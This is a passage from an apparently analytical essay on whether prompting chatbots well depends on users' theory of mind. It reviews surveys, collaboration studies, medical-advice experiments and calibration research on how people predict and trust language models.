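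This argument has a gap, because predicting a calculator's answer to 7 × 8 also requires us to understand the symbols, but doesn't require us to attribute beliefs to the calculator. Frankish's test questions were about where the novelist Honoré de Balzac married. A user who understands English and expects true answers to factual questions can predict "Ukraine" from the design stance. To show that users need more than this, Frankish would have to use requests that people could reasonably interpret in more than one way.

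### The deadline and the steering group

The system model works very well for missing facts. A user can usually replace "It does not know my deadline" with "the deadline is not in its context" without changing any predictions, including that the chatbot will plan without the deadline.

The plainer description can even be more accurate. A colleague who heard the deadline last week will probably remember it, but whether a chatbot has it depends on a setting. Saßmannshausen and Wagener cite research showing that models lose information from the middle of long inputs, which might surprise a user who thinks the model has "read" the document. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the intentional stance, yet argues that it can be significantly harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. A change of context easily alters what a model appears to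 believe, and the model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

The system model works less well for the charity worker's original request. A complete inventory of the context would include both the words "as we agreed" and the report's heading about actions agreed by the steering group, but it would not show whether the language model will connect them. To predict that, the charity worker has to consider how a reader with those twelve pages and no memory of Tuesday would interpret "we".

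A defender of the system model could answer that the chatbot produces whatever continuation its training makes likely, so the user only needs to ask what is likely. That is true, but it doesn't save the user much work, because nobody can calculate those probabilities by hand. There is no rule to look up for "as we agreed", as there is for "else" in C, so in practice people estimate the probabilities by imagining how somebody would read the request.

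Experience is a more plausible substitute for theory of mind. A heavy user may have noticed that models tend to give repeated words too much weight, and could predict the mistake from that pattern alone. This would be behaviour-reading applied to software. But it works best for requests like those the user has seen before, and the most defensible version of the argument was about unfamiliar tasks.

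None of this requires the chatbot to have a mind. Users need the intentional stance because they can't work out the chatbot's replies from its physical workings. Dennett's Martians, who can predict behavior from physics alone, could do without it even for people. Someone trying to guess the end of a detective novel has to consider what the butler knows and wants, even though the butler is fictional. Similarly, asking how a helpful assistant would understand a request can correctly predict the chatbot's reply simply because training has made its replies resemble such a person's.

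So premise 5 is only partly right. A system model is enough for noticing that a fact is missing, but predicting how the chatbot will take an ambiguous request usually requires attributing an interpretation to it, or at least treating it as if it had one. Some critics think this convenience isn't worth the confusion it causes. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) considers the intentional stance harmless for thermostats but confusing with chatbots, because their fluent replies encourage people to take the stance literally.

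### What people say they think of chatbots

When asked, people place ChatGPT somewhere between a machine and a person. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people about the mental capacities of ChatGPT and other entities. They rated ChatGPT's capacity to think above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience, meaning the capacity to feel things, below that of every other entity except robots. Stone also varied whether a news story described the technology in human-like or computational terms, which made no difference to the ratings.

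Other surveys find the same gap between thinking and feeling, but their figures for consciousness vary widely. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) describe a survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which 67% of 300 US residents attributed some level of consciousness to ChatGPT. People who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), though a correlation cannot show which came first. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites a nationally representative survey in which only 10% believed that ChatGPT was sentient. Much of the difference probably comes from the wording of the questions, since attributing "some level" of consciousness to something is a weaker claim than calling it sentient.

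Unlike Stone, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) found an effect of framing, which they report in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. They made three short videos based on Dennett's stances, presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The 470 participants, some of whom saw no video, then rated 40 mental capacities on a seven-point scale. The companion group gave higher ratings than the other groups for cognitive capacities (5.0 against 4.5) and emotional ones (2.2 against 1.6). A second experiment with 604 people, nine months later, found the effect again. A five-minute video may influence people more than a news story does. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings, which agrees with Stone's finding that computational language made no difference.

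The videos had little effect on what people did. In the second experiment, participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of prewritten replies from a fictitious model called Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. The one exception was that people who had seen the machine video agreed with 57% of the replies that contradicted themselves, compared with 62% across all the groups.

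These surveys cannot show how people think when they write a prompt. Someone who gives a chatbot five out of seven for "knowing things" may mean that it literally knows things, that it acts as if it does, or may be using the phrase as shorthand, and the questions don't distinguish between these. A general opinion of a chatbot's mind is also different from keeping track of what it has seen, because a person could rate its thinking very highly and still forget that it didn't see Tuesday's conversation. Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring prompting when they asked people how confident they were of getting language models to do what they wanted. The groups that had watched the tool and machine videos were more confident than the group that had watched nothing, but nobody tested whether they were better at it.

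## Studies linking users' social skill to results with AI

If good prompting takes theory of mind, people who are better at judging what others know should get more out of a chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested this using data from 667 people, who each answered some questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning alone and others with a chatbot. The chatbot was either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

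People working alone got about 56% of the questions right, according to *Want to get better at using AI?*, a Northeastern University article about the study. GPT-4o alone got 71% right and Llama alone got 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that help from GPT-4o raised people's scores by 29 percentage points, and help from Llama raised them by 23. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama alone did much worse than the people it helped.

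The data probably come from a public dataset that Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) describe in *ChatBench*, which has the same two models, subjects and design. Several hundred online workers each answered twelve questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models, three alone and nine with an unnamed "AI Chatbot". One question asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500, to the nearest hundred. Participants earned ten cents for each right answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question, but otherwise they could use it however they liked.

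### Solo ability and collaborative ability

Raw percentages are a poor way to compare people, because some people get harder questions than others. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, which examiners use to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In simplified form, their model is:

log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − b

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ + a − b

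Here θ is the person's solo ability, κ is their collaborative ability, a is the particular AI model's contribution, and b is the question's difficulty. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of a right answer, 1 means about 73%, and −1 means about 27%.

As an illustration, suppose Ana and Tom have the same solo ability, θ = 0, but Ana's collaborative ability is 1.5 and Tom's is 0.5. Working alone on a hard question with b = 1, each has a 27% chance of getting it right. With a chatbot with a = 0.5, Ana's log-odds rise to 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, which is a 73% chance, and Tom's rise to 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, which is 50%. They would be expected to score the same on an exam without AI, but the chatbot raises Ana's chance on this question by 46 percentage points and Tom's by 23.

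On an easy question with b = −1, both would start at 73%. Ana would rise to 95% and Tom to 88%. With the same abilities and the same chatbot as before, they would gain only 22 and 15 points because they have less room to improve. This may explain part of Riedl and Weidmann's finding that AI helps most on difficult questions and that people who do badly alone gain the most.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) report that a statistical model with two abilities predicted people's answers better than a model with one. The improvement was 50.9 units (standard error 10.2) of expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts answers that were not used to fit it. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference that large relative to its standard error.

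Skill at solving problems alone and skill at working with AI can be distinct and still be correlated. Riedl told Northeastern University that the people who did best alone were still the best with AI, though their lead was smaller. *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators* (2025), a blog post by the makers of a tool for assessing how people work with AI, concludes nearly the opposite, that skill at solving problems alone does not predict success with AI.

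People could also have gained by copying the chatbot's answers, which takes no social skill. Riedl and Rosas checked for this using questions that the AI could not solve alone. Users did better on these with AI than without it, by 0.80 (interval 0.59 to 1.01). If the units are log-odds, as is usual in such models, that would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 69%. The people who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI could solve, with a correlation of 0.80. Copying therefore can't explain all of the improvement, but some of it may come from thinking about a question for longer, since about half the ChatBench participants had to answer each question alone before they could discuss it with the chatbot.

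Riedl and Rosas also found that their statistical model's predictions did not improve when it let users differ in how they coped with harder questions. They take this as a sign that collaborative ability is a stable, general skill. It includes knowing what to delegate, how to question the AI and how far to rely on its answers. Theory of mind could contribute to all of these, but so could experience with chatbots. If the data are from ChatBench, the model used only nine answers with AI from each person, which is little evidence about any one individual.

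### What theory of mind predicted

Theory of mind predicted how well people did with AI but not how well they did alone, and this is the most important result for the argument about prompting.

Riedl and Rosas also estimate how much AI helped someone with a theory-of-mind score of zero. The estimate is −0.07 in log-odds, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, and they conclude that AI gives such a person no benefit. The study did not detect a benefit, but the interval is too wide to show that there is none. Someone with a 50% chance of success alone might fall to 30% with AI or rise to 67%, which would be a fairly large benefit.

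In Riedl and Weidmann's study, the chatbot's replies also tended to be better on questions where a participant did more perspective-taking than usual. Because this compares each participant with themselves, differences in intelligence and education between people can't explain it. The abstract and project page give the direction of this effect but not its size, so it is hard to say how much a user could gain by making more effort.

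How much these results mean depends on how Riedl and Weidmann measured theory of mind. They did it by looking at what participants typed to the chatbot, according to *Your Smartest Employees Might Be Your Worst AI Collaborators*. The post lists examples of messages and habits that would indicate strong or weak theory of mind. At least one of them, a user typing "stomach hurts sharp pain", can hardly have come from a study of maths, physics and moral reasoning, so some of the examples are probably the blogger's own. Most of them also have explanations that don't involve theory of mind:

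| What the user does | Counts as | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions being a beginner in physics | Strong | Following advice about prompts |
| Asks whether the chatbot could be wrong | Strong | Knowing that chatbots make mistakes |
| Asks for the answer as a fraction instead | Strong | Having read the question carefully |
| Types "answer this question" without the question | Weak | Believing that the chatbot can see the page |
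| Asks how many years are in a decade | Weak | Wanting to finish quickly |

The fourth row is similar to a mistake that Riedl described to Northeastern, where participants asked for help with "this question" without saying what the question was. Riedl's explanation is that they had not taken the time to understand what information the chatbot did or didn't have. But the chatbot in ChatBench was part of the same survey as the questions, so it was understandable to assume that it had access to them. Some chatbots can now read the page a user is viewing. The participants may have thought about what information the chatbot had but been wrong about how the software worked. In that case, they needed a better system model, which one sentence of instructions could have provided.

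### Cause or symptom?

Scoring theory of mind from prompts has a more basic problem. Suppose two people are working on the question about rounding to 500. One types in the whole question with its four options, adds that they are bad at maths and asks for an explanation. The other types "which number is not 500". A researcher gives the first person a high theory-of-mind score because they provided context, and the chatbot gives them a better answer for the same reason. The score would then predict the quality of the answer even if neither person had thought about what the chatbot knew.

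Inferring users' theory of mind from their prompts is open to a circularity objection, because it is already widely accepted that better prompts tend to get better answers. Riedl told Northeastern University that the key driver is a person's theory of mind being "somehow reflected in how I prompt it". That may be true, but a study that measures only the prompts can't show whether people wrote better ones because they considered what information the model had and lacked.

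Riedl and Weidmann's results rule out some other explanations. If the theory-of-mind score were measuring intelligence or general effort, high scorers should also have done better working alone, and they did not. A fixed trait is also unlikely to explain the differences found when comparing the same person on different questions.

However, we would also expect these results if the score measured only good prompting habits. Someone who always types in the full question will do better with a chatbot but no better when working alone. Knowledge of the subject could explain the differences between questions, since people explain a problem more clearly when they understand it. The chatbot's replies can also affect the score. A user can ask for an answer "as a fraction instead" only after getting one in the wrong form, so a bad reply can lead to a message that counts as good theory of mind.

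A better design would measure theory of mind separately, before participants saw the chatbot. Markiewicz and colleagues used a separate test in their study of pairs of strangers. If scores on such a test predicted success with AI, the circularity objection would not apply.

### What users left out

ChatBench shows more directly how conversations go wrong. Chang and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o answered correctly 50 times out of 50 when given the full text. They then examined more than 300 conversations in which users discussed one of these questions with GPT-4o and still submitted a wrong answer. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%.

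Chang and colleagues found that users had often asked a related but different question, sometimes leaving out information that a maths problem needed. People asking chatbots for medical advice also leave out important details. In 69% of the failed conversations, the user's opening question was not a close rephrasing of the original. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same could be true of up to two thirds of all conversations in the dataset. Another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations, so these percentages are rough.

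These failures support premise 3 of the argument, that a good answer depends on closing the gap between what the user knows and what the model has. They give less support to premise 4, that users have to represent what the model has and lacks, because all the information was on the screen and the gap was easy to close. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-4o alone by sending it the question and the answer options with no further instructions, and in maths it did significantly better than people did with its help. A participant whose only belief about the chatbot was that it had to be given the question could have typed in every maths question in full, accepted every answer, and probably beaten the average user.

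That rule would have worked less well with Llama, which made more mistakes. Users reached the right answer on some questions that a model almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half of those conversations the chatbot gave them the answer, and in the others they chose it without the chatbot's help. Chang and colleagues suggest that the users' prompts enabled the model to find the answer. That may be right in some cases, but the researchers selected these conversations because they ended well, so some of the answers will also have been lucky.

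The apparent benefit of teamwork also depends on how researchers test the model alone. *Your Smartest Employees* emphasizes that people with Llama, at 78%, beat GPT-4o alone, at 71%. But GPT-4o's score depends heavily on the answer format. On a public leaderboard that Chang and colleagues cite, where the model has to reply with a single letter, it got only about half of the high-school and college maths questions right. It did better when it could answer freely, as in an ordinary chat.

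### Leading people and leading AI agents

Another study avoids the circularity problem by measuring social skill before participants worked with AI. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, tested 249 people as team leaders. Each leader first took several tests alone, including one of fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) and one of emotional perceptiveness (the ability to recognise what other people are feeling). The leader then worked through six puzzles with teams of three people and six with teams of three AI agents. Half the leaders started with people and half with AI.

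Psychologists call this type of puzzle a hidden profile. Each member of a team has some clues that the others lack, and nobody has enough to solve the puzzle alone. For example, the team might have to work out which of five possible causes made a machine faulty. The leader questions the followers, puts the clues together and divides 100 points among the five causes. If the clues rule out three causes and leave the other two equally likely, the best answer gives those two 50 points each.

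A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and a leader one standard deviation below average solved 10%. People who did well with human teams usually did well with AI teams too. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correction for measurement noise. When Weidmann and colleagues controlled for leaders' individual skills, such as their ability to solve similar puzzles alone, the correlation was 0.52, or 0.69 with the same correction. Whatever makes someone good at leading people through these puzzles seems mostly to help in leading AI agents too.

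Emotional perceptiveness correlated with success in leading both people (0.45) and AI agents (0.37), and the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant. After controlling for fluid intelligence, the correlation for AI fell to 0.24. After controlling instead for skill at solving the puzzles alone, it was 0.16 for AI and 0.26 for people. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for about 14% of the variation in leaders' results, 0.24 for about 6%, and 0.16 for less than 3%. This kind of social skill is therefore only modestly linked to success with AI, and much of the original correlation seems to arise because perceptive people were also better at reasoning.

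Weidmann and colleagues also found that successful leaders of both people and AI asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams. They tended to use words like "we" and "us". Writing more did not help. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion had better results with people, but not with AI. Northeastern's article about Riedl's research recommends empathy, and Riedl talks about "good old-fashioned soft skills", but this result suggests that only some soft skills, such as asking good questions but not being warm, carry over to working with AI agents.

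### Emotions, beliefs and missing clues

Recognising emotions is different from inferring beliefs. Someone may see that Sally is upset without knowing where she thinks her marble is, and vice versa. The argument about prompting concerns beliefs and knowledge, so emotional perceptiveness is at best an indirect measure of the relevant skill. It isn't obvious why it should help people lead AI agents, which probably gave them few emotional cues. Perceptive people may do better because they pay closer attention to what others say, or just because they take more care over tests and puzzles.

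The puzzles also reverse the usual problem in prompting. The charity worker who wanted a report shortened had to realise what information the chatbot lacked and provide it. In a hidden-profile puzzle, everyone knows from the start that the followers have information the leader lacks, and the leader's main job is to ask for it. Many people do use chatbots to get information they don't have, but someone could be very good at asking for it and still write "Shorten the report as we agreed" without explaining what was agreed.

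Neither study shows that people who do better on an independent test of inferring beliefs get better results from AI. Riedl and Weidmann looked at a skill close to inferring beliefs, but they apparently inferred it from the prompts. Weidmann and colleagues used a separate test, which measured how well people read emotions.

Neither study shows that social skill causes the better results. Weidmann and colleagues randomly assigned leaders to several human teams, which provides good evidence that some leaders make their teams better. But nobody can randomly assign a leader's emotional perceptiveness, and people who score well on it will differ from others in many ways that the researchers did not measure. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Ben Weidmann is an author of both. Riedl and Rosas co-wrote the later paper that interprets Riedl's results.

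The models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, also date from 2024 and are much weaker than those people use in late 2026. With newer models, users' theory of mind could matter less or more. A stronger model is more likely to detect that a question is missing and request it, and it needs less help with school maths. But people now give these systems much longer tasks, and a task that takes a day probably involves more unstated assumptions than a multiple-choice question.

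### Brain scans of expert prompters

Al-Khalifa, Almansour and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompting Brain*, looked for signs of prompting skill in the brain. They scanned 22 people, with an average age of about 22, and grouped them by their scores on a ten-item questionnaire about prompting. They classed the 12 who scored above 37 out of 50 as experts and the other ten as intermediates. The researchers describe the work as a pilot study.

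The experts had stronger brain connections in the left middle temporal gyrus, which is involved in language, and the left frontal pole, which is involved in planning. The p-values were below 0.03 and 0.05. With so few people and so many parts of the brain to compare, differences like these can easily arise by chance.

The study's results on slow brain activity are also confusing. When Al-Khalifa and colleagues analysed each group separately, the experts had a higher ratio of slow to fast brain activity in three networks. In one visual network, for example, the ratio was 63.0 for experts and 36.7 for intermediates. When they analysed all 22 people together, the experts had a smaller share of slow activity, though in different parts of the brain. The researchers interpret both findings as possible signs of more efficient processing. If both more and less slow activity can indicate efficiency,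 it is hard to see what result would have counted against the idea.

The study has little bearing on theory of mind. The researchers did not test participants' theory of mind, and the questionnaire covered clear wording, knowledge of techniques, checking the AI's answers, and ethical and cultural sensitivity. Participants lay still in the scanner with their eyes open and wrote no prompts, so the scans cannot show what experts' brains do when they write one. Even if a larger study confirmed every difference, the experts might just be people who have read more about prompting.

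### Assigning perspective-taking at random

An experiment could avoid most of these problems by having some people take the chatbot's perspective while others work as they normally would. Riedl ran a similar experiment, described by Riedl and Rosas, with AI agents in place of people. Groups of ten agents had to propose whole numbers that added up to a hidden target, without knowing the group's size or each other's guesses. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

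Riedl randomly assigned groups of AI agents to one of three conditions. In the first, agents received no special instructions; in the second, they received distinct personas; and in the third, they were told to think about what the other agents might do. Only groups in the third condition settled into a stable pattern of working together. Groups did better only when their agents both adjusted to the shared target and took on different roles.

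Because Riedl assigned the instructions at random, we can be fairly confident that they caused the change in coordination. But we can learn little about human users from the experiment. A language model's response to the words "think about what other agents might do" might be unrelated to how people respond to training in perspective-taking.

A version with people would need at least three groups. One would practise rereading each prompt from the chatbot's position, as the handout *Writing Good Prompts* recommends. Another would get a checklist of what to include (the full task, the audience, the length and the purpose). The third would spend the same time on something unrelated. All three would then use a chatbot for several kinds of task they had not tried before, and judges who did not know anyone's group would rate the results.

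Comparing the perspective-taking group with the checklist group would be the most informative. If the two groups did equally well, people could apparently get the benefit by following a rule, without considering the model's perspective. The perspective-taking group should do better on tasks where the important missing detail is not on the checklist, such as the trustees' upcoming vote in the charity worker's request.

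## What happens when users' picture of the model is missing or wrong

The people in Riedl and Weidmann's study did better with a chatbot than without one, but in a larger study of medical advice, a chatbot didn't help people, and in one respect it did harm. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine they were ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they considered relevant. Four other doctors drew up the list of acceptable conditions.

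Bean and colleagues randomly gave each participant one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or put them in a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. If a third of the people with chatbots named a relevant condition, for example, about 47% of the control group would have. People with chatbots were right about what to do next less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time.

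### Where the right condition got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to see how often a relevant condition came up at all:

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

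On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the answer. Of the three models, Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, though the margins of error for the conversations overlap.

The researchers read 30 conversations closely to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One user whose scenario was about gallstones never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

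The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. Two users given the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues count this as inconsistency, but only the second user had said that the headache came on suddenly. That detail may explain the different advice, and the first user probably didn't know it mattered.

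### How much a better picture would have saved

In the experiment, a participant who realised that the chatbot had only what they typed could have typed in the whole scenario. That could have prevented much of the loss between scenario and conversation, as the models did very well with the full text. Typing in everything would also have worked for the maths questions in ChatBench.

Real patients have no written scenario to copy. Someone with gallstones may know that the chatbot can't feel their pain but not that they should mention where it hurts. This is a problem for the argument about prompting, because knowing that the model lacks information isn't enough to work out which details to give it. For that, users need some medical knowledge or someone to question them. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason, and a model could do the same by asking for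 missing information.

They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. They told it to use everyday language, keep its messages reasonably short and act as if it had no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far above the rate for people but well below 94.9%. Some of the loss may therefore come from describing a case in a few short messages, whatever the user believes about the chatbot.

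The loss between the conversation and the user's answer has a different cause. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. Picking well required medical knowledge, such as whether a headache was more likely to be meningitis or a migraine, and knowing more about chatbots would not have given them that.

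A better picture of the chatbot could have led participants to be less selective. The scoring required only one relevant condition and did not penalise wrong ones, so a participant who copied down everything the chatbot mentioned would have scored about as well as the conversations themselves, which scored 66% to 73%. Participants would only have had to believe that the chatbot's list probably contained something relevant. Copying the list would have improved their scores, but a sick person who did the same still wouldn't know whether to call an ambulance.

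A few participants revealed what they thought of the chatbot when they explained their choices. Two seem to have judged it as they would a person, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another apparently held back some symptoms on purpose, to check later whether the conditions the chatbot suggested fitted them. This was a clever test, but it also gave the chatbot less information to work with.

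*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found that novices with access to language models did worse on many benchmarks than the models did alone. The researchers think this may be partly because novices made poor decisions about when to rely on the model. The participants deferred to the models a great deal but not completely, and earlier studies had found that novices relied too little on models that were better than they were.

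### The human generalization function

To decide when to rely on a model, people have to predict where it will succeed. They can't test it on every question, so they try a few and extrapolate. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to extrapolate the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), which is a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly once that person has seen its answer to another question, x′.

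These beliefs affect how well a model does in practice, because people give it the questions they think it can answer. Vafa and colleagues define a model's human-deployed performance as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is question x's share of the model's work, t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all questions. The questions depend on what people have come to believe about the model, whereas an ordinary benchmark uses the same formula with a fixed set of questions.

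As a result, a more capable model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models, to which we can add numbers. Suppose a test has 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus (which students normally learn last). Model A can do all the arithmetic but no calculus. Model B can do all the arithmetic and multivariable calculus but no single-variable calculus. A scores 33% on the whole test and B scores 67%.

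A user who tries model A soon finds that it can't do calculus, so they give it only the 100 arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The same user sees model B answer some arithmetic and some multivariable calculus, and assumes that it can do easier calculus too. They give it all 300 questions, and it gets 100 wrong. Human-deployed performance, the share of correct answers on the questions the user gives the model, is therefore 100% for A and 67% for B, although B can answer every question that A can.

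Model B has still produced twice as many right answers. Whether it is worse for the user depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, A scores 100 and B scores 200 − 100c, so B is worse only when c is greater than 1. It may be for drug doses but probably isn't for birthday party ideas.

### 18,972 judgments

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey to see how people generalize. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

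For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the other. Seeing a model correctly answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, should tell people little about its arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs where a change was likely. People's responses were regular enough that the researchers could predict from the text of two questions whether people would revise their estimate. The researchers expected wrong answers to change people's minds more often than right ones.

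People's generalizations could be reasonable and still be wrong. Llama-2-70B correctly calculated a quantity in economics, which made people more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It also kept track of which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle but failed to do so in an almost identical one.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. The researchers also weighted wrong answers so heavily that a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on the model. Under that weighting, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, scored best, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

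The difference behind that conclusion is tiny. In the high-stakes setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 mean that people would be roughly 60% confident in both models' wrong answers, and only one or two percentage points more confident in GPT-4's. The survey asked about unnamed, hypothetical models, and the researchers trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on the responses to estimate what people would believe about GPT-4 and the others. All eight models are long out of date, so the ranking is only of historical interest, but the example of models A and B doesn't depend on it.

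### Hard for people, easy for the model

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people generalize badly because they expect a model to find the same things difficult as humans do. They call this human projection. It leads people to treat failure on an easy question as strong evidence of low ability in the subject, and success on a hard one as strong evidence of high ability. These inferences are sensible when applied to people, and examiners use statistical models based on them.

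Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 school maths questions. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right and people got 67%. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, including some that almost everyone gets right. The researchers asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would answer particular questions correctly, and 222 others to predict the same for a randomly chosen person. When 10 more people in every 100 had failed a question, participants' estimates of success were about 6.5 percentage points lower for a person and 3.2 lower for ChatGPT, though ChatGPT's actual success rate hardly changed.

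When judging ChatGPT, participants relied on how hard a question is for people about half as much as they did when judging a person, but for this model they should have hardly relied on it at all. As the theory predicts, they also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy question than after seeing it fail a hard one.

Current models fail far fewer school maths questions, and they may also be easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical method that infers a belief from some of a model's responses and uses it to predict others. For example, it can predict a model's decisions from its probability estimates. The method worked much better on more capable models, which is a reason to treat such models as if they had beliefs, as Dennett recommended. However, the method predicts what a model will do, not whether it will be right,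 and a user trying out a chatbot doesn't have such a method to help.

### Confidence and accuracy

Within a single conversation, people have to judge each answer from the text in front of them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. They had 301 people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. They then compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users normally can't see. This is the probability the model assigns to its answer.

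The researchers found a calibration gap, meaning that the model's internal confidence matched its accuracy more closely than people's confidence in its answers did. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People's overconfidence would probably do less damage in everyday use, where a larger share of the answers are correct.

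People's confidence also distinguished a model's right answers from its wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did, a difference called the discrimination gap. When one right answer and one wrong answer from a model are picked at random, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People's confidence was higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

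Part of this gap arises because the text of some answers contains no sign that the model is unsure, so users can't detect its uncertainty even if they try to take its perspective. But people also misread the signs that were there. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This may be a habit from dealing with people, since someone who can explain an answer at length has often understood the subject, whereas a language model can produce a long explanation whether or not it has.

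People were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

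This remedy depends on the model's confidence being well founded, and often it is not. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current models are overconfident on average, as people are, although reasoning models give more nuanced estimates. A user who takes a current model's stated confidence at face value will therefore trust it slightly too much, even if they understand the words perfectly.

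A friendly tone can raise trust too. For *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues had 115 people chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 on topics such as biology and relationships. For about half of them, the researchers varied how warm and how competent the chatbot was. On a seven-point scale, the warmest version scored 1.3 points higher than the coldest for human-likeness and 0.6 points higher for trust. Competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no clear effect on human-likeness. Trust depended mainly on competence, as it should, but also on warmth. The researchers did not measure whether the extra trust led anyone to accept a wrong answer.

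### Expecting a chatbot to behave like a person

Early researchers of prompting attributed some of beginners' difficulties to habits learned from dealing with people. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed people without AI expertise trying to design a chatbot by writing prompts. The participants tended to try ideas as they occurred to them instead of testing prompts systematically, and they generalized from too few examples. They also brought expectations from giving instructions to people. A new colleague who follows an instruction once has probably understood it, but models of the GPT-3 generation could follow an instruction in one conversation and fail to follow it in the next.

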